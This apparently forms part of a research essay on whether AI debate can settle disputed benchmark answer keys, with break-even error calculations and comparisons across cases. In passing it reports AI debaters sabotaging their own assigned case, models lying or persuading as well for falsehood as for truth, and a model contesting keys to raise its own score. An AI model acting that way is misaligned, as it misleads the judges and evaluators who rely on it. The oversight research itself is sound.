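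A debate that ends with the right answer could easily have got there by luck, because arguments for the right verdict are often bad. For 648 programming problems, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 argue both that a given program worked and that it didn't. Expert programmers found problems in 323 of the arguments that had reached the right verdict. Such faults are hard to spot. When an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the best model tested explained what was wrong 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the human baseline.

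The best models are better at finding errors in science. On the flawed GPQA solutions, the top model named the same first error as the expert 69% of the time. OpenAI's o3 reached about 79% when it could also see the correct solution, so some errors were hard to find but easy to recognise. GPT-4o could tell flawed solutions from sound ones about as well as some stronger models but was much worse at identifying the flaw. Such a model would make a poor challenger because it would object to flawed answer keys but give the judge incorrect reasons.

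A flawed GPQA solution resembles the explanation behind a wrong key because an expert has tried to make it convincing. Researchers could have a defender argue for such a solution, then check whether the challenger finds the step marked as flawed and whether the judge believes the challenger. Recchia and colleagues tested models only as critics, not as debaters. They also warn that the flaws they used are partly artificial. GPT-4 drafted the flaws for GPQA, and experts revised most of them but accepted 33 unchanged.

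### Whether persuasion favours the truth

The main evidence for using persuasive debaters comes from the reading experiments. Khan and colleagues found that greater skill helped the truthful side more, and Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people produced better verdicts than debates between less skilled models. In the tasks Kenton and colleagues tested, every debater was more convincing when it argued for the right answer, and stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts. If the same holds for disputed keys, maintainers should use the most persuasive models available for both sides.

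But on the questions most like disputed keys, where no article was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found no clear sign that the truthful side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill. The truthful side still had an advantage, so strong debaters need not do harm, but there is no good reason to expect stronger ones to do better. Other evidence suggests entrenchment, including the results of Chen's and Jiang's teams. Wynn and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one model calmly gave a true answer and another gave a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge often chose the false answer and was very sure about it.

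I would not expect the truthful side's advantage to transfer fully even where it is large, 

because in these experiments the debater with the wrong answer usually had to argue against what it could see was true. It had read the story and knew what happened, and its training had discouraged it from lying. The defender of a wrong key may find the writer's reasoning as convincing as the writer did. Kenton and colleagues found that consultants misled judges more often with wrong answers they would have chosen themselves than with wrong answers the researchers had assigned. They suspect that those questions were simply harder, which would be true of many disputed keys as well. Judges caught GPT-4 in the reading experiment partly because it lied badly, and a defender who has made an honest mistake has no lie to catch.

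## When a verdict should change the key: error rates compared across the cases

A judge who is usually right can still make a benchmark worse. If nearly all the contested keys are correct, wrongly overturning even a small share of them can introduce more errors than the judge fixes.

### The break-even point

Let q be the share of contested keys that are wrong. A procedure with correction rate s leaves q(1 − s) still wrong, and a false-overturn rate of f adds (1 − q)f new errors. Afterwards, the error rate among the contested keys is

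q(1 − s) + (1 − q)f

This is an improvement only if corrections outnumber new errors:

qs > (1 − q)f, which is the same as q > f/(s + f)

Of the main cases, only DeepFact reports both rates. With s = 0.80 and f = 0.17, the break-even point is about 18%, or one wrong key for every four or five right ones.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 contested keys. MMLU's error rate comes from Gema and colleagues. The two rows for Humanity's Last Exam count an answer as wrong whenever reviewers disputed it, which probably overstates the errors. The last row uses the 69 unanimous disputes that EconoTimes reported and counts the six unresolved keys as right.

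| Keys contested | Wrong before | Corrected | Right keys spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every MMLU key (6.5% wrong) | 65 | 52 | 163 | 176 |
| Every key in part of Humanity's Last Exam, at the organisers' 18% | 180 | 144 | 143 | 179 |
| The same, at FutureHouse's 29% | 290 | 232 | 123 | 181 |
| MMLU keys that all twelve models reject (91% wrong) | 913 | 730 | 15 | 198 |

The last column hardly varies, because DeepFact's specialists misjudged about a fifth of the challenges both when the label was right and when it was wrong. If every key is contested, the benchmark's error rate therefore becomes roughly the judge's instead of the question writers'. That would help a benchmark with 29% wrong keys, but it would nearly triple the errors in MMLU.

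In the last row, about 14 of the 69 keys would be wrong after the judge ruled, compared with at most eight if the maintainers adopted the models' answer without a judge.

So there is an upper limit as well. Suppose the challenger's answer is right whenever the key is wrong. Accepting every challenge then leaves a share 1 − q wrong, and a judge improves on that only if

q < (1 − f)/((1 − f) + (1 − s))

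A judge with DeepFact's error rates is worth consulting when between roughly 18% and 80% of the contested keys are wrong. The cybersecurity audit falls inside that range, with 238 wrong keys and 653 right ones. The judge would correct about 190 of the wrong keys and wrongly change about 114 of the right ones.

Counting faulty questions instead of wrong keys overestimates q. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford AI Lab's method, only about one in 30 of the faulty GSM8K questions had a wrong key, so contesting them all would have meant a q of around 3%. In the medical audit, 25 of the auditor's 136 flags ended in a verdict that the key was wrong or outdated. That is 18%, almost exactly the break-even point. Maintainers should therefore set aside grading faults and bad wording before they start a debate.

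### How far the borrowed rates can be trusted

DeepFact's rates come from a small set of claims with only two possible labels, most of them containing planted errors, and from specialists who heard no defender. Nobody knows whether the rates hold for chemistry questions or for a debate. If s could be anywhere from 65% to 90% and f from 7% to 37%, the break-even point could be anywhere from 7% to 36%. The conclusion about MMLU is safer than the exact figures, because even a judge who corrected every wrong key would need an f below 7% to improve MMLU's answer key overall.

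The calculation also assumes that f stays the same when somebody contests every key, but letting the challenger stay silent when it agrees with the key prevents most wrong changes to correct keys. DeepFact's challenger objected only when it disagreed, and it disagreed with 23 of the 87 hidden claims that the specialists had labelled correctly. It got four of those 87 labels wrongly changed (about 5%) and 32 of all 56 wrong labels corrected (57%). At those rates, the break-even error rate for a whole benchmark drops from 18% to about 7%. MMLU's error rate would rise only from 6.5% to 7.1%, and a benchmark that started at 29% would end at about 16%.

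Experiments can also produce lower error rates than maintainers would see in a real dispute. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* warns against telling a debater that its answer is wrong, because current models may then sabotage their own case. If the wrong side always did this, the judge would score 100%, but maintainers couldn't reproduce that result because they don't know which side is wrong.

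### What persuasion does to the two rates

A more persuasive defender lowers s. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes an AI-built answer key that approves an application because the application meets a rule about transformer capacity. People who read the documents rejected it under an eligibility clause in a later regulation. A skilled defender could explain the capacity rule accurately and in detail, and a judge unaware of the later regulation would have little reason to look for it.

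A more persuasive challenger raises f. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and checked the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of these questions had wrong keys. The models had missed others because they were hard, depended on an image, or referred back to another question. When a question depends on an image or another question, a challenger who sees only its text could argue persuasively that the correct key doesn't follow, and a judge with the same text would probably agree.

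The break-even point depends only on the ratio of f to s, so either halving s or doubling f would raise it from 18% to about 30%. A more persuasive defender also saves right keys, and a more persuasive challenger also exposes wrong ones. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* showed in its MMLU-Pro debates how much f depends on who defends the key, but it did not measure s there, so the ratio is unknown.

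Using debate to settle a disputed key rests on the hope that arguing for the truth gives one side an advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the truth, but AI persuaders, which were more persuasive overall, did not. When people had little confidence in their answer, AI systems were equally persuasive for truth and falsehood. Falsehoods did relatively worse only when the person was already confident of the truth, which is when a judge has little need for a debate.

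*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) is more encouraging. It found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, and it presents this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But this helps with a disputed key only if the model defending the key doubts it, and a model that shares the question writer's mistake won't.

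Who speaks first may also matter. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that debate can make judgements less reliable because an early argument, once repeated, anchors the rest of the debate. If the defender opens with the writer's explanation, the debaters may spend all their turns on it and never consider whether the question calls for a different approach.

### A wrong key that looks verified

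The error rate doesn't capture all the harm of entrenchment. Suppose a benchmark has 100 wrong keys, and an expert check planned for next year would correct 50 of them. A debate with an s of 40% corrects 40 now. If the maintainers then cancel the check because the other keys have survived a challenge, 60 wrong keys remain instead of the 50 the check would have left, even if the debate made no right keys wrong.

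AI checkers also behave differently when told that an answer is certain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested how well seven models found mistakes in worked physics solutions. When the models were told that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct, the share of faulty solutions they flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below the share they flagged when shown no answer.

The researchers also paired sound solutions with a wrong "correct" answer. The models flagged errors in these solutions 58 percentage points more often, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. A wrong key that has survived a debate could likewise incline a judge to find a flaw in the sound work of a later challenger that gave the right answer.

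*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found something similar in exam marking, where deferring to the key was useful as long as the key was right. Without a solution, five AI markers all gave full marks to 13 answers that a human had given zero. With the correct official solution, that happened only twice. But with a false solution, all five gave zero to five answers that the human had marked as fully correct.

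*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) argues that a faulty test of benchmark validity no longer works as a safeguard, and that readers can't see the fault in the test's numbers because they are using those numbers to decide what to trust. While repairing one fault in their own audit, Li, Fan and Zhuang introduced another, which they noticed only by inspecting individual outputs. For the same reason, maintainers who publish a verdict should also publish the debate arguments, so that readers can see what the judge relied on.

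### The cases side by side

| Case | Who raised the dispute | Were both sides argued? | Who judged | What counted as the truth | What happened to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Expert validators | No | The benchmark's team | Agreement between experts | Unchanged, but Diamond leaves out most disputed questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam, full re-check | Experts and models | No | Internal experts | Their judgement | Kept, revised or marked uncertain |
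| Humanity's Last Exam, nine disputes | An AI solver | No | Four AI models | Their votes | Unchanged |
| MMLU | Twelve models in agreement | No | Experts and two researchers | Their judgement | Errors reported |
| Medical exams | An AI auditor | Partly; the auditor could not reply | The AI defender | Agreement between the two | Question left out of a second score |
| FrontierMath | An AI-assisted review | Not reported | People | Their judgement | Corrected, or question removed |
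| Physics benchmarks | A model whose answer differed | No | Doctoral students | Their agreement, or a third review | Question excluded from the score |
| DeepFact | AI fact-checkers | Partly; a written rationale stood in for a defender | The specialists who wrote the labels | Known answers to 143 hidden claims | Replaced |
| MMLU-Pro | Nobody; the rules required an attack on every key | Yes | AI models | The key | Unchanged |

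Only DeepFact had correct answers that did not depend on the judge or the key, and only the MMLU-Pro debates had two sides answering each other, so no case had both. In most of the other cases, the judge's decision counted as true, so a judge persuaded of a wrong answer would look the same in the results as one who was right.

In every case where maintainers changed keys, people made the final decision. The cases differ most in how the disputes arose, and therefore in q, the share of disputed keys that are wrong. At least 91% of the MMLU keys that all twelve models rejected were wrong, compared with perhaps 1% of the keys in the MMLU-Pro debates. A procedure that worked well on the MMLU keys could replace many correct MMLU-Pro keys with wrong ones.

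### What to do when the challenger wins

Replacing the key is the riskiest response. Suppose the key is right but the challenger wins. System A gave the right answer, B gave the challenger's wrong answer, and C gave another wrong answer. The table shows the points each system receives.

| Response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the right key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accept both answers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
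| Mark as uncertain and don't score | – | – | – |
| Remove the question | – | – | – |

Replacing the answer turns A's one-point lead over B into a one-point deficit. The other responses only erase that lead, and accepting both answers at least keeps A ahead of C.

With the same judge and the same 1,000 MMLU keys, replacing the key whenever the challenger wins leaves 17.6% of the keys wrong. Removing the question instead takes out 52 wrong keys and 163 right ones, and leaves 785 questions, of which 13 (1.7%) have wrong keys. Removal lowers the error rate whenever the challenger wins against a larger share of wrong keys than of right ones, however small q is, so a judge can be reliable enough to use for removing questions even if it is far too unreliable to use for replacing keys.

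This also removes 163 sound questions. They are likely to be the ones for which somebody can make a good case for a wrong answer, which are often the hardest. Removing them makes the benchmark easier and brings the scores of strong systems closer together.

How many cases maintainers lose also depends on what they count as a dispute. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, readers reached a different outcome from the AI-built key in 18 of 60 cases. The researchers dropped those cases rather than relabelling them, because they had built other parts of the test around the key's answer. In 36 of the remaining 42, the readers agreed with the key on the outcome but not on which clauses decided it. The researchers originally planned to drop those too, which would have left six cases.

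Accepting several answers suits a question with more than one defensible answer. One Humanity's Last Exam physics question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The key assumes 10⁷, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* points out that 10⁶ is equally standard. If the maintainers accepted the answers that follow from either value, the question would still test whether a system can do the rest of the calculation. But if one of the accepted answers to a question is wrong, systems will keep getting credit for it.

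Marking a question as uncertain has the same effect on the score as removing it, but keeps the question, the key and the arguments on record. An expert can restore the question later, so this is the best default when the challenger wins and no expert is available. Replacing the key should require more than a debate win, such as a calculation that anyone can rerun or a specialist's decision. None of these responses helps when the defender wins with a wrong key, so maintainers should also record unsuccessful challenges.

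### When a model helps to revise its own test

A model that challenges keys can gain from its own mistakes. Suppose all the keys in a 1,000-question benchmark are right, and the model answers 200 questions wrong and contests each of those keys. With DeepFact's f, it wins about 35 disputes and gains 3.5 percentage points for false answers. A rival that had answered those 35 questions correctly loses 3.5 points, so the gap between them shifts by seven points in the challenger's favor.

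The bias can arise even when the verdicts are correct. *Beyond Accuracy* made two corrections that are probably right, since it checked the original exam materials, but it looked for wrong keys only where at most one of the scored models had matched the key. Correcting such a key can take a point from at most one model and may give a point to all the others, so corrections found this way nearly always raise scores.

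The simplest protection is not to score the models that helped check the answer key. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a Claude model as auditor and scored no Claude models. Marro and colleagues kept the models involved in a dispute off the panel that judged it. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the researchers barred both debating models from the test, but they accidentally consulted Fable 5, which they later scored, when settling about three disputed labels. They disclosed this and found that leaving Fable 5 out did not change their main conclusion.

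Excluding a model doesn't exclude related models, and a benchmark is of little use if no leading model may take it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers a way to include models with a stake in the result. The researchers compared their own AI judge, JEV, with GPT-6 Astra on 990 labelled items. People who could not see the labels re-judged every item that either system had got wrong, plus a sample that both had got right. The sample can reveal wrong labels that both systems had matched. The researchers reported the corrected scores as a check on their result, not as new accuracy figures.

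Maintainers who only need to know which of two systems is better can save expert time by sending experts only the disputed keys on which the systems' answers differ. When both systems give the same answer to a question, the key doesn't affect the gap between their scores.

Maintainers should set the rules before they see any results. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* planned to require that 95% of its supposedly correct answers be correct, but only 23 of the 40 it checked were. It dropped the requirement, reported the figure and added an analysis that excluded the doubtful cases. That was honest, but a company revising a benchmark that ranks its own product would be under more pressure to find a convenient exception.

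### Errors that the debaters and the judge share

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges who each independently misjudge 20% of disputes would reach the wrong majority verdict about 10% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues with 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Eight models from different families reviewed the papers, and nine AI adjudicators decided which to accept. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews.

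This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences presumably used them to make their decisions and anyone who read them was therefore more likely to reach the same result. Conferences can also be wrong. The result may still reflect blind spots shared by reviewers and adjudicators, but better evidence of this is that all eight AI reviews together left out 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had mentioned. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

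A panel judging a disputed key may agree only because its members have read the same arguments. Judges should at least record their own answers before they read the debate.

Telling a model to disagree may not help either. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers to medical questions, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones. Only counter-evidence the researchers had searched for made a real difference. A challenger that shares the defender's beliefs therefore needs a way to search for evidence.
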